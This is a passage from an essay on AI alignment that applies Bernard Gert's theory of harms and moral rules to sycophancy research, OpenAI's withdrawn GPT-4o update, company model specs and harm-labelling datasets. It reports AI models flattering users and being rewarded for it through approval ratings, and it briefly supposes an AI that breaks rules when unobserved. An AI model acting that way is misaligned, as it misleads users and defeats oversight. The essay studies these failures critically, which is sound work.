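Researchers have tested whether people approve of answers that are bad for them mainly by studying sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whatever the merits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than the humans did. They then ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in which some participants received sycophantic advice and others did not. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response. In the other, they talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives.

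People who received the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain these effects.

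The experiments compared similar groups who received different advice, so they are good evidence that flattery changed what people intended to do. They don't show that anyone came to harm. A woman who refuses to apologise to her sister may lose the relationship, and her grief would be a harm on Gert's list. But the participants reported their intentions soon after getting the advice, and nobody followed their relationships for a year. Some participants with real conflicts may also have been right not to apologise. The experiments do establish that people's ratings would reward a model for giving one-sided advice.

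### Disempowering conversations

To see what happens outside experiments, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They protected users' privacy by having AI models classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her own values. They called this disempowerment potential, and separately counted conversations that showed signs of actual disempowerment.

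Severe cases were rare. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000, or roughly one in 1,300, with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the traffic and carried minimal risk, while the rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a 2026 study of people seeking personal guidance, quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

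Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. But where there were signs of actual disempowerment, people who seemed to have acted against their own values, or on judgements that weren't theirs, rated the conversations worse than average, and some said they regretted what they had done. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated them well.

If a user sends her boyfriend an angry message that Claude wrote, she may see the result the next day and wish she hadn't, so her later preferences can correct her earlier ones. A user who comes to believe during a conversation that her neighbours are spying on her doesn't get the same chance to regret it, because she judges the conversation by the belief it gave her. Both conversations would count as harmful under a standard based on informed preferences, but developers can't learn from thumbs-up data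 what a user would think if she were informed.

Unlike the experiments, the study uses real conversations, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't assign people to them at random. Vulnerable people may both have riskier conversations and rate them more generously. Few users rate anything, and transcripts seldom show what a person did next. Gert also doesn't name disempowerment as a basic harm, though false beliefs about one's neighbours can easily lead to anxiety.

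### The model OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this and other changes weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering answer 1, while users' ratings give the candid answer 1 and the flattering answer 3. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid answer wins by 1.9 to 1.2. If they make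 up half, the flattering answer wins by 2.0 to 1.5. With the same scores, the flattering answer wins whenever the ratings make up more than a third of the total.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Users liked the new version in trials that compared it with the old one, and OpenAI released it.

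This is the company's own account of an update that changed several things at once, so it can't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also includes no count of people who were hurt. Defenders of preferences can cite the episode as support, since users' complaints helped get the model withdrawn. But the users who gave ratings were reacting to single answers, while those who complained had usually seen many. If complaints are the better guide, a developer needs something other than the reactions themselves to decide which reactions to trust.

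### The case against preferences as the target

Better data might solve some of these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the trouble lies deeper, in treating preferences as the basic material of alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. They divide the usual approach into four claims:

1. People's behaviour can be modelled as an attempt to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible.
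2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, which means they weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Their objection to the first claim is that a ranking of options leaves out most of what people value. Suppose one judge picks the cautious answer about Anna's shin because it is safe, and another picks it because it is polite. The judges agree here but will disagree when the polite answer is dangerous, and we can't predict that from their recorded choices. A single scale of value also assumes that people can always say how much of one thing makes up for another. Many can't say how much time with their children a promotion is worth,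 so any exact figure a model assigns them is made up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to the second claim resembles the case against desire-based accounts of rationality, because expected utility theory limits only how a person's preferences fit together. The theory therefore doesn't rule out the preference of the man who wants to die in agony, and the third claim implies that an AI system should help him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility.

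*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while talking to AI systems. If a chatbot gradually persuades a lonely man that he prefers its company to his friends', it will satisfy his preferences by keeping him talking. If a developer measures only his satisfaction, this chatbot does as well as one that served the preferences he already had. To tell the two chatbots apart, the developer needs to look at something else, such as how the man came to have the preference or what happened to him. Gert's list helps with the second. If the man has lost the pleasure he took in his friends and feels more anxious, he is worse off by the list, however content he is with the chatbot.

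### The case for preferences

Defenders of preferences can accept most of these criticisms and still ask who should decide what is good for people if the people themselves don't. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI writes that it wants its models to follow instructions within set limits rather than pursue the benefit of humanity as the models judge it. It says that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons for avoiding this.

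The argument is serious because of the scale involved. When it withdrew the flattering model, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default couldn't suit them all. A priest or doctor with a mistaken idea of the good life affects the people who consult him, but the same mistake in a chatbot would reach hundreds of millions, many of whom disagree with its makers about religion, family and work. Relying on preferences lets people live by their own ideas and doesn't require the developer to have a correct theory of well-being.

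This supports letting people decide about their own lives, which is different from training models on average approval. Maria and Paul, the patients described earlier, ranked a small risk of death and a lifelong ache differently. If 70 per cent of judges rank them as Maria does and prefer an answer recommending the drugs, while 30 per cent side with Paul and prefer one recommending surgery, the usual formula scores the first answer about 0.85 points higher. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend drugs to everyone, including Paul. Judges might prefer a third answer that asks the patient how much the ache matters to him, but the model would learn to ask only if the judges valued asking, and the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

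Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate the norms for an AI system's role. This still relies on preferences, since people negotiate partly for what they want, but it changes when people are consulted. A man might agree in advance that chatbots shouldn't encourage anyone to stop taking prescribed medicine, and later give a thumbs-up to one that encourages him to stop.

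Gert's account keeps much of what makes preferences attractive, because rational people may rank the harms differently and the list includes no ideal of how to live. But it requires the developer to accept a small official theory, that some things are bad for people whatever they want. Developers who defend preferences have adopted something like this theory in their own rules.

### Where the companies rely on what users want

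OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

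The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) put "root" rules at the top, where neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override them. Most other rules are defaults, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, cancels the default against swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found this structure fundamentally unchanged.

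The new Spec warns against satisfying people too literally. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how a user would respond if she had relevant information or more time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it. But it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

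This is close to the informed-preference standard, except that the model uses informed preferences to choose what to tell people and leaves the decision to them. It should tell Anna that a sore shin can be a fracture and that an X-ray would show whether hers is. It has nothing to add about her worn knee, which she already understands. An adviser who followed Gert would count the worn knee as a harm but could also leave the decision to her.

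OpenAI also limits what models may infer from preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should adapt its style to people's preferences. Users can also ask it to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. The rule targets the kind of answer that received higher ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

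In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also asks Claude to consider a person's deeper goals as well as her immediate request, and to give weight to her long-term flourishing. Claude may let people depend on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, it can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also appeals to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone, according to which flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. This resembles Gert's appeal to what people already agree on, but Gert drew a short list of harms from that agreement, while Anthropic draws a fuller picture of a good influence. Mowshowitz notes a related contrast, that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

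### The harms they name, and Gert's five

Both companies also forbid some things whatever the user wants. OpenAI calls its broadest prohibitions red lines, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision did not change them. The detailed root rules on self-harm, delusions and physical danger come from the 2025 version. Anthropic has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, and some protections that businesses using Claude can't switch off. The table shows the main examples beside Gert's list.

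| Gert's harm | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No help with suicide, genocide or weapons of mass destruction | No serious help with mass-casualty weapons; safety information whenever a life is at risk |
| Pain | No help with torture; no feeding of delusions that may cause distress | No manipulating users against their interests |
| Disability | Only as part of physical harm | Only as part of harm in general |
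| Loss of freedom | No help with forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance | No help with seizing illegitimate, absolute power over society |
| Loss of pleasure | No firm rule | No firm rule |

The companies mostly list kinds of wrongdoing, whereas Gert listed what happens to the victim. His list can often explain why an act is on theirs. OpenAI's list, for example, includes torture, which causes pain, and forced labour, which takes away freedom. Gert's list can also help with unforeseen cases, where a model given only a list of forbidden acts has to guess whether a new act belongs on it. But the companies' more specific rules are easier to apply, because a model can recognise a request to enhance a virus more reliably than it can estimate how much freedom someone would lose.

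Some firm rules protect things that aren't on Gert's list of harms, including privacy and copyright. In OpenAI's 2025 examples, the model gives out a mayor's office number but not her personal one, whether or not the person asking would misuse it. Gert could justify many of these rules by his rule against breaking the law, or by the harms that tend to follow when they are broken. The 2026 revision moved a little further toward protecting things outside his list. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. He thinks the change is a mistake, though most of the important elements remain.

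No firm rule mentions loss of pleasure, perhaps because it is usually gradual and rarely caused by a single conversation with a chatbot. The evidence on flattery suggests that loss of pleasure deserves attention. If a man stops seeing his friends because a chatbot keeps telling him he is right about them, he may not have broken any rule or asked for anything dangerous, and he will probably rate every answer highly.

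The companies are also stricter about harm to others than about harm to the user. Anthropic tells Claude that when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to himself, it should generally err on the side of his autonomy. OpenAI makes an exception for self-harm and for people who seem to be losing touch with reality. In one of its 2025 examples, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels wonderful, senses that universal truths are near and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. OpenAI recommends that the model suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone he trusts, rather than look for flights. A healthy man who asked for the same flight to see the Northern Lights would get it. OpenAI treats the two men differently because the first shows signs of mania, which Gert would call a malady.

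## From harming oneself to a rule about harming others

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's firm rules concern harm to people other than the user. Under Gert's definition, harming other people is not in itself irrational. A vandal who smashes car windows because he feels like it, sure that nobody will catch him, acts immorally but not irrationally. Gert admitted that this result was disconcerting, but he wanted an account of rationality with no moral content.

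If the vandal thought the police might catch him, smashing windows for fun would usually be irrational, because he would be risking a fine or a prison sentence. Under Gert's definition, fear of getting caught can therefore make it irrational to harm others, and computers can remove that fear. *Computing and the Ring of Invisibility* (Moor and Endicott, 1991), co-written by Gert's Dartmouth colleague James Moor, compares computing to the ring in Plato's *Republic* that lets a shepherd become invisible, kill the king and take his kingdom. One of its examples is Stanley Rifkin, a consultant who used a bank's computer codes to send $10.2 million to Switzerland, and who might have escaped if he hadn't bragged about it. Moor and Endicott add that people who act through a computer are often far from their victims, which can make the harm seem less real.

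Fear of the police gives an ordinary vandal a self-interested reason not to harm others, but an AI system may not have even that. If an AI agent can't feel pain and has nothing of its own to lose, nothing it does can harm it, so on Gert's definition none of its actions is irrational, not even wiping a hospital's files. If the agent could suffer, rationality would require it to have an adequate reason for harming itself, but still not for harming the hospital's patients.

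### From self-protection to a public rule

Gert filled this gap by asking which rules rational people would put forward for everyone they deal with. His argument, which *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory* sets out in outline, runs roughly as follows:

1. Every rational person avoids the five basic harms unless she has a reason not to.
2. To find rules that everyone can accept, people rely only on beliefs that all moral agents share. Gert called this putting on "the blindfold of justice".
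3. These shared beliefs include that anyone can harm anyone else, that nobody wants to suffer harm, and that everyone makes mistakes and can fall for a lie.
4. Each person therefore favours a public rule against causing the five harms, because it protects her. She can't reserve an exception for herself or her friends, since the blindfold hides who would gain from it.
5. Anyone who refused to endorse the rule would look dangerous to other people and would run a greater risk of harm from them. The shared beliefs give nobody an adequate reason to take that risk, so it is irrational not to endorse the rule publicly.

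With the blindfold on, the vandal doesn't know whether he is the man with the hammer or the owner of the car. He knows only that some people would have a little fun and others would lose their property. Since he could be one of the people who lose, he would want a rule against vandalism. The rule still applies to him when he takes the blindfold off. Gert thought that people can leave a game if they dislike its rules, but that others won't let them opt out of morality.

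### The moral additions

Only the first step comes directly from Gert's account of rationality. A rich man with armed guards knows that he is safer than most people, and Gert's definition of an irrational action does not require him to set that knowledge aside. He has to do so only if he wants to agree with people who have no guards, and he can be rational without wanting that. The blindfold is therefore a moral addition to the account of rationality. Gert acknowledged that he had not derived morality from rationality and impartiality, and said that the close relationship among the three justified morality.

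Impartiality is another addition, and someone has to decide whom it covers. A gangster may treat his gang members impartially and rob everyone else. Gert held that morality must protect at least all moral agents and former moral agents who can still feel, but he thought rational people could disagree about including anyone else. An AI developer would surely want to include small children, who are not yet responsible for their actions, but the argument above doesn't require it. A developer could also draw the group too narrowly by building an assistant that is impartial among its paying customers but careless toward everyone else.

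Obeying the rule is the addition that matters most. Gert's argument shows at most that the vandal must endorse the rule in public, and he can do that while still smashing windows in secret. According to the course notes, rationality requires people to endorse morality (under the blindfold) but only allows them to act morally. Acting morally is always allowed because, if obeying a rule doesn't harm someone, obeying can't be irrational. If it does harm her, then either the harm is great enough to justify breaking the rule or the considerations in favour of the rule give her an adequate reason to accept the harm. But breaking the rule may be rational too. An AI system that recited the rules correctly and broke them whenever nobody was watching would be in the same position as the vandal.

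The argument for endorsing the rule also assumes that whoever endorses it can be harmed. If an AI system can't be harmed, it risks nothing by refusing to endorse the rule. People can still demand that the system follow the rule, because its actions can harm them. But the reason for the rule is then people's interests, not the system's own rationality, and developers have to build in obedience.

Some AI researchers have hoped to show that reason itself forbids harming others. *Safety without alignment* (2023) draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that everyone must respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as his own, and that denying this is self-contradictory. If Gewirth was right, the vandal contradicts himself, and a machine that reasoned well enough could discover that it must not harm people. The paper cites a proof of the principle in modal logic, the logic of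 necessity and possibility, but the proof establishes the principle only if its premises are true. The vandal needs freedom to act, but he can want it without claiming that other people owe it to him. It is then hard to see why he must owe them theirs, so Gert's more modest view seems safer.

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses a test of consistency instead. A man steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. His plan is ethical only if he can rationally believe that he could still carry it out if everyone with the same reasons did the same. He can't rationally believe this, because shops would start locking up their watches. The vandal's plan fails in the same way if car owners would respond by hiring guards. If cars were impossible to guard, however, everyone could go on smashing windows and the plan would pass,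 so the test needs to be supplemented with a list of harms. Gert's rule forbids the vandalism in both cases because it deprives people of their property.

### Moor's core values

Moor (1998) used the same pattern to judge computer policies. *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* lists core values that he thinks human beings share: life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. He notes that even the most evil villain wants these things for himself, so wanting them is a sign of being rational but not enough for being ethical. Moor, like Gert, then adds the moral requirement to respect other people and their core values.

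Moor then considers six policies for a web browser. Some involve cookies, which he describes as information about a user's preferences that a website leaves on the user's computer.

| Policy | Moor's judgement |
|---|---|
| Destroy information on the user's hard disk | Unacceptable |
| Secretly take information from the disk | Unacceptable |
| Leave a cookie without telling the user | Better than theft or destruction, but it may involve deception |
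| Leave a cookie and tell the user | Better than leaving it secretly |
| Leave nothing permanent and take nothing | Perfectly acceptable, because it does no harm |
| Let the user accept or refuse cookies | Better still, because the user has both knowledge and control |

Moor expected some disagreement. One person might think stealing data is worse than destroying it, and another might prefer no cookies at all because users will misunderstand the choice. He pointed out that facts, such as how often users misunderstand, could settle part of this. But he thought nobody who took the ethical point of view would accept theft or destruction.

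A ranking based only on self-interest would be different. A company that could steal its users' data without getting caught might put theft first, since it would gain the data and lose nothing. Theft comes near the bottom only because Moor also counts the users' losses. His added step helps less in choosing between the last two policies, since neither harms anyone. That choice depends on weighing the convenience of cookies against the chance of confusion, and respectful people can weigh these differently.

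### When a policy harms some people and helps others

Respecting everyone's core values isn't enough to decide what to do when every option hurts somebody. For these cases, *Just consequentialism and computing* (Moor, 1999) borrows Gert's test for exceptions to moral rules. People must first rule out any policy that a rational, impartial person could not let everybody follow. They may then choose among the remaining policies by how much good each does.

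Suppose a manufacturer secretly sells products with defective chips. Anyone who allowed this would have to let every other manufacturer do it too, and she would then be in danger from the things she buys. No rational person would accept that. But a rational, impartial person would accept some harmful policies. An airline that finds a dangerous bug in its flight software should ground its planes, although the delays harm passengers, because any such person would accept delays to avoid a significant risk of death. Moor adds that people wearing Gert's blindfold may still weigh harms differently, so some policies will remain in dispute.

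Moor also applied the test to selling discs full of personal information about a country's citizens. The software company Lotus planned a database of 120 million Americans in 1990 and dropped it after a public outcry. Moor argued that even if these discs never hurt anyone, allowing them would allow anybody to impose similar risks for a similar gain. The argument also applies to AI developers, since a developer may be right that its own risky policy will turn out well and still be unwilling to let its competitors adopt it.

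In the same year, Gert (1999), in *Common morality and computing*, argued that his system clearly forbids illegally copying software for a friend. Like the vandal, the copier need not be irrational, since she may risk very little, but she means well and the vandal does not. Gert thought that people do far more harm by acting immorally for the sake of their family, colleagues or country than for themselves. An AI assistant that will do anything for its user could do harm in the same way.

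Moor discusses a version in which the friend is a poor graduate student who could never have bought the program, so the company loses no sale. He replies that if the copier may break the law to benefit a friend, so may everyone else, and not only by copying software. *Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) also defends Gert's conclusion and extends it to other common excuses for copying.

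Moor's reply depends on describing the act very broadly. Letting everyone break laws to help their friends would be disastrous, but letting people copy programs for students who can't afford them might do little damage. To try to stop people from choosing whatever description suits them, Gert asked the same ten questions about every case. They cover the rule being broken, the harms at stake, what the victim believes and wants, any special duties between the people involved, and the goods gained. They also cover whether the act prevents or punishes another violation, whether there is a better alternative, whether the act is intentional, and whether the situation is an emergency. Two cases are of the same kind if all ten answers match.

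These questions make it relevant that no sale was lost, so the narrow description is fair. But people would have to judge for themselves whether their friends could have paid, and they would tend to conclude that their friends could not. Gert's test takes this bias into account because it is about what would happen if everyone knew that such copying was allowed. This supports his answer better than the prospect of general lawlessness does.

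### Gert's rules in AI research

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a 1991 workshop paper, the computer scientist James Gips looked for an ethical theory that a robot could follow. He thought that measuring and adding up people's happiness would be extremely difficult, but that Gert's ten rules could be the basis of an automated reasoning system. The rules sometimes conflict, though, and he described Gert's test for exceptions as "reasonable but tough to implement". Language models have removed part of the difficulty, because they can describe a case in words and answer Gert's ten questions about it, but their answers may be wrong.

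*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. It suggests using Gert's common morality as a "moral floor", a set of limits on serious harm, deception and coercion that stay the same for every user and country. Developers could adapt a system to local customs and personal tastes within those limits. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) presents 300 test scenarios based on three of Gert's rules.

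All of these works use Gert's moral rules. Nobody appears to have proposed his definition of an irrational action as a standard for AI, which is understandable, since the definition alone doesn't forbid an AI from doing anything. But the rules are incomplete too, because, as Stratton-Lake observes, Gert's system contains no duties to oneself. People who harm themselves for no good reason are therefore irrational but not immoral. Someone who donates a kidney and someone who stops taking her insulin may both be acting within the moral rules, so an assistant that relied only on those rules would have trouble explaining why it should treat their requests differently.

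*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* comes close to Gert's approach without using it. Gabriel argues that an AI designed to respect the interests of everyone in a group would be less likely to harm other people. This works only because the AI counts everyone's interests, which is again a moral addition. Gabriel also warns against relying on the idea that reason determines which ends are worth pursuing, because philosophers disagree about whether it does and which ends it favours. Gert's definition is less open to this objection than most, since it allows almost any end that doesn't harm the person pursuing it.

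### A procedure for an AI system

The procedure below is a reconstruction. It combines Gert's definition with his public rule, and neither Gert nor Moor proposed it for AI. When a user asks for help with an action, the system asks:

1. Would the action cause the user one of the five basic harms, or significantly raise her risk of one?
2. If so, would it benefit anyone enough for a significant number of otherwise rational people to accept that harm?
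3. Would carrying out the request break one of Gert's ten moral rules toward anyone, including the user? If so, would an impartial rational person let everyone break the rule in cases of the same kind?
4. Given these answers, should the system help, ask for more information, warn the user or refuse?

The first two questions come from the definition of irrationality, and the other two are moral. The third covers the user too, because to the system she is another person. A user who hurts herself breaks no moral rule, but an assistant that helps her may be causing pain to someone other than itself. Her consent usually makes this acceptable, since most people would want everyone to be free to get help with risks they have chosen sensibly.

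Suppose a woman asks the assistant to help her prepare to give a kidney to a stranger. The operation will hurt, carries a small risk of death, and gives her no medical benefit. Pain and death are on Gert's list of harms, so she needs a reason to go ahead. Saving or prolonging the stranger's life is a reason, and enough sensible people would accept the exchange to make it adequate. It is adequate only because benefits to other people count. Keeping both kidneys would be equally rational. Because she consents, no impartial person would forbid others to help her, so the assistant can draft questions for the transplant team and help her plan her recovery.

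A man with type 1 diabetes asks for a plan to stop taking insulin because the injections are a nuisance. Without insulin he will die. An assistant that went by his preferences would have to ask whether he minded dying, but death is on Gert's list of harms whatever he says. Avoiding unpleasant injections is a reason to stop, but hardly anyone would give up their life for it. The assistant still has to judge whether the reason is adequate, but this is easy once death counts as a harm, because the harm is so much greater than the benefit. The list alone would be enough if a man with type 2 diabetes no longer needed insulin and his doctor had told him so. Stopping would do him no harm, so he would need no reason.

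The assistant should refuse to write the first man a plan for stopping, because the plan would help kill him and few people would want advisers to hand out such plans on request. It should explain the danger, urge him to speak to his doctor at once, and ask what makes the injections such a nuisance. If he has a severe fear of needles, he may have a volitional disability in Gert's sense. If he can't afford the insulin, he lacks freedom. Stopping would be a bad idea in either case, but the two problems call for different kinds of help.

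A climber then asks for a training plan for a mountain that kills, say, one in fifty of the people who attempt it. That risk of death is significant, so he needs a reason too. He expects great pleasure, and many climbers who are careful about their health, work and money consider that adequate. The climb is therefore rationally allowed, and the assistant can write the plan and include safety advice. This case depends on whether his reason is adequate for the size of the risk. If nine in ten climbers died, very few people would accept the danger for the same pleasure. Between those extremes, the assistant should give the climber the benefit of the doubt. The third question would matter if he planned to hide a heart condition from his climbing partner, since he would then be deceiving her about a risk to her life.

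Finally, a user asks an AI agent to delete another firm's customer records. The firm won a contract he wanted, and he would enjoy seeing it in trouble. The agent has access through a system that both firms use, and the user is certain that nobody will trace the deletion. He therefore expects no harm to himself and, like the vandal, needs no reason for his act to be rational, though his enjoyment would be one. The first two questions give the agent no grounds to refuse, and neither would a standard based on satisfying the user.

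Only the moral steps protect the other firm. Deleting the records takes away its resources and presumably breaks the law. Its owners don't consent, there is no emergency, and the user could compete for the next contract instead. If everyone knew that AI agents might destroy anyone's records to please a user, nobody's records would be safe, including the user's. No impartial rational person would allow that, so the agent must refuse. Its job is to serve the user, but Gert held that no job can create a duty to do something morally unacceptable, just as the driver of a getaway car has no duty to help bank robbers escape.

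The answer could change with the facts, but not merely because the user wants the deletion more. If the records were the user's own, deleting them would wrong nobody. If they were stolen medical files that the other firm was about to publish, deleting them would prevent a serious harm, and impartial people might disagree about whether agents should act on their own authority in such cases.

### Whether an AI may override an irrational choice

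Suppose the man with type 1 diabetes says he will stop taking his insulin whatever the assistant thinks. He is acting irrationally, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant may lie to frighten him or contact his family without his permission. Culver and Gert held that even a doctor needs more than a competent patient's irrationality to justify forcing treatment on him.

Refusing to write the plan is easier to justify than overriding the man's decision. A refusal leaves him free to stop on his own and doesn't deceive him. A lie breaks the rule against deception, so it is justified only if people would publicly allow it. If everyone knew that assistants lied about medicine whenever they judged a user irrational, people would have less reason to believe their warnings, including true ones about insulin. Assistants would also make mistakes, since they often know only what the user has typed.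 The man might have misdescribed his illness or left out what his doctor said. Most impartial people would probably reject a policy of such lies.

Calling for help is harder to rule out. If the man wrote that he had stopped two days ago and was now vomiting and confused, many people would want an assistant to be able to call an ambulance. Others would worry about assistants that report private conversations. The two groups could agree on all the facts and still rank the loss of privacy and the risk of death differently. Gert thought that law and politics have to settle what to do in practice, even when the moral disagreement continues. Until then, a developer should be willing to tell users what rule it has adopted, because Gert's test doesn't permit exceptions that work only while people don't know about them.

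## Turning the list into labels and measurements

An AI system that followed the procedure above would first check whether an action causes one of the five basic harms. To train or test a system on that question, a developer needs people whose answers largely agree, and then needs the system's answers to match theirs. Psychiatrists tried to write a list like Gert's into an official standard long before AI researchers did.

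### The list in the psychiatric manual

Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver defined a malady as a condition that causes or threatens a basic harm, and they meant the definition to cover mental disorders as well as physical ones. The American Psychiatric Association came to use very similar words in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM).

The first two editions of the DSM contained no definition of mental disorder. *The Biopolitics of Defining “Mental Disorder”* (Kinghorn, 2013) traces the later definitions to Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who helped settle the dispute over whether homosexuality was an illness. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from the manual in 1973. Spitzer justified the removal by arguing that mental illnesses regularly cause distress or impair a person's functioning in general, and that homosexuality does neither. He made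 distress and disability part of the definition in DSM-III (1980). The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, extended the definition to conditions that significantly raise a person's risk of "death, pain, disability, or an important loss of freedom".

These are four of Gert's five harms, in his order, with only loss of pleasure missing. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that he and Culver influenced the wording. A patient who no longer enjoys anything, but isn't distressed and still does his job, suffers a harm on Gert's list but not obviously one on the manual's. The risk clause does cover people who feel well, such as a cheerful, energetic man in a manic episode who is about to give away his savings.

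*Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares all six definitions that the association has published. The risk clause remained in DSM-IV and its revision but was dropped from DSM-5 in 2013. DSM-5 defines a mental disorder as a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotional regulation or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. Such disorders are only "usually associated" with distress or disability, so a condition can now meet the definition without harming anyone.

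*Mental Disorder*, an article on the need for an accurate definition, criticises the change on grounds that Gert would have liked. It argues that theories and moral, cultural and religious values affect judgements of distress and disability less than they affect judgements of dysfunction. Other critics whom Vacca and colleagues discuss think that requiring harm protects people who merely depart from social norms. Amoretti and Lalumera, by contrast, would leave harm out of the general definition and use it, where it helps, in the criteria for particular disorders.

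DSM-IV had moved toward what Gert asked for in 1992 by requiring distress or impairment for most diagnoses, including those for unusual sexual interests. Conservative religious groups then worried that paedophilia would count as a disorder only if it distressed the person who had it. Gert could reply that abusing a child is gravely wrong whether or not the abuser is ill. But their worry shows the risk of using a single label, "harmful", both for what hurts the person in question and for what hurts somebody else.

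The manual is weaker evidence that people can apply the list consistently. Kinghorn argues that the definition never played a major role in revising any edition, and Spitzer acknowledged that he and his colleagues wrote the 1980 definition after making the main decisions. Clinicians have had more practice with the requirement that a disturbance be "clinically significant", which works as a threshold for harm, but their judgements about it have low or modest reliability, according to a 2005 paper by Jablensky that Vacca and colleagues summarise. A committee of experts could agree that death, pain, disability and loss of freedom are bad for patients, but it was harder to agree on how much of them a patient must suffer to meet the threshold.

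### Labelling actions by the rules they break

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses Gert's work more directly, basing a survey for language models, called MoralChoice, on his ten moral rules. Each scenario offers two actions. In 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into her. In 680 ambiguous ones, both actions have drawbacks. For example, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander all his money, and you can either freeze his account or let him gamble.

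Language models wrote most of the scenarios. GPT-4 produced 1,142 candidates for the clear set. The researchers removed duplicates and kept the scenarios that at least two of three human labellers judged clear. For the ambiguous set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each rule, and selected others from 2,000 that an older OpenAI model produced in the same style.

Three labellers then answered ten questions about the actions, one for each rule. All three agreed about violations 83 per cent of the time in the clear set and 70 per cent in the ambiguous set. At least two agreed 99 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively.

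These figures are less impressive than they look, because most actions break only one or two of the ten rules, so "no" is usually the right answer. Three people who ignored the scenarios and each said "yes" at random one time in ten would still all agree 73 per cent of the time, nearly always on "no". Scherrer and colleagues don't correct for this, and they give one figure for all ten rules together, so labellers might agree almost perfectly about death and hardly at all about loss of pleasure. Also, about 90 per cent of the labellers lived in the United States.

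The questions also narrow Gert's rules. Labellers had to say whether an action *directly* results in a death, inflicts pain or impairs an ability, and whether it *intentionally* restricts freedom or takes away pleasure. A manager who carelessly leaves a fire exit locked does none of these things, although he raises everyone's risk of death and reduces their freedom to leave. Gert's account covers risks, so a system trained on these labels would learn a narrower notion of harm than his. The researchers also told labellers to count effects on animals equally with effects on people, which makes the labels broader in this respect than his theory requires.

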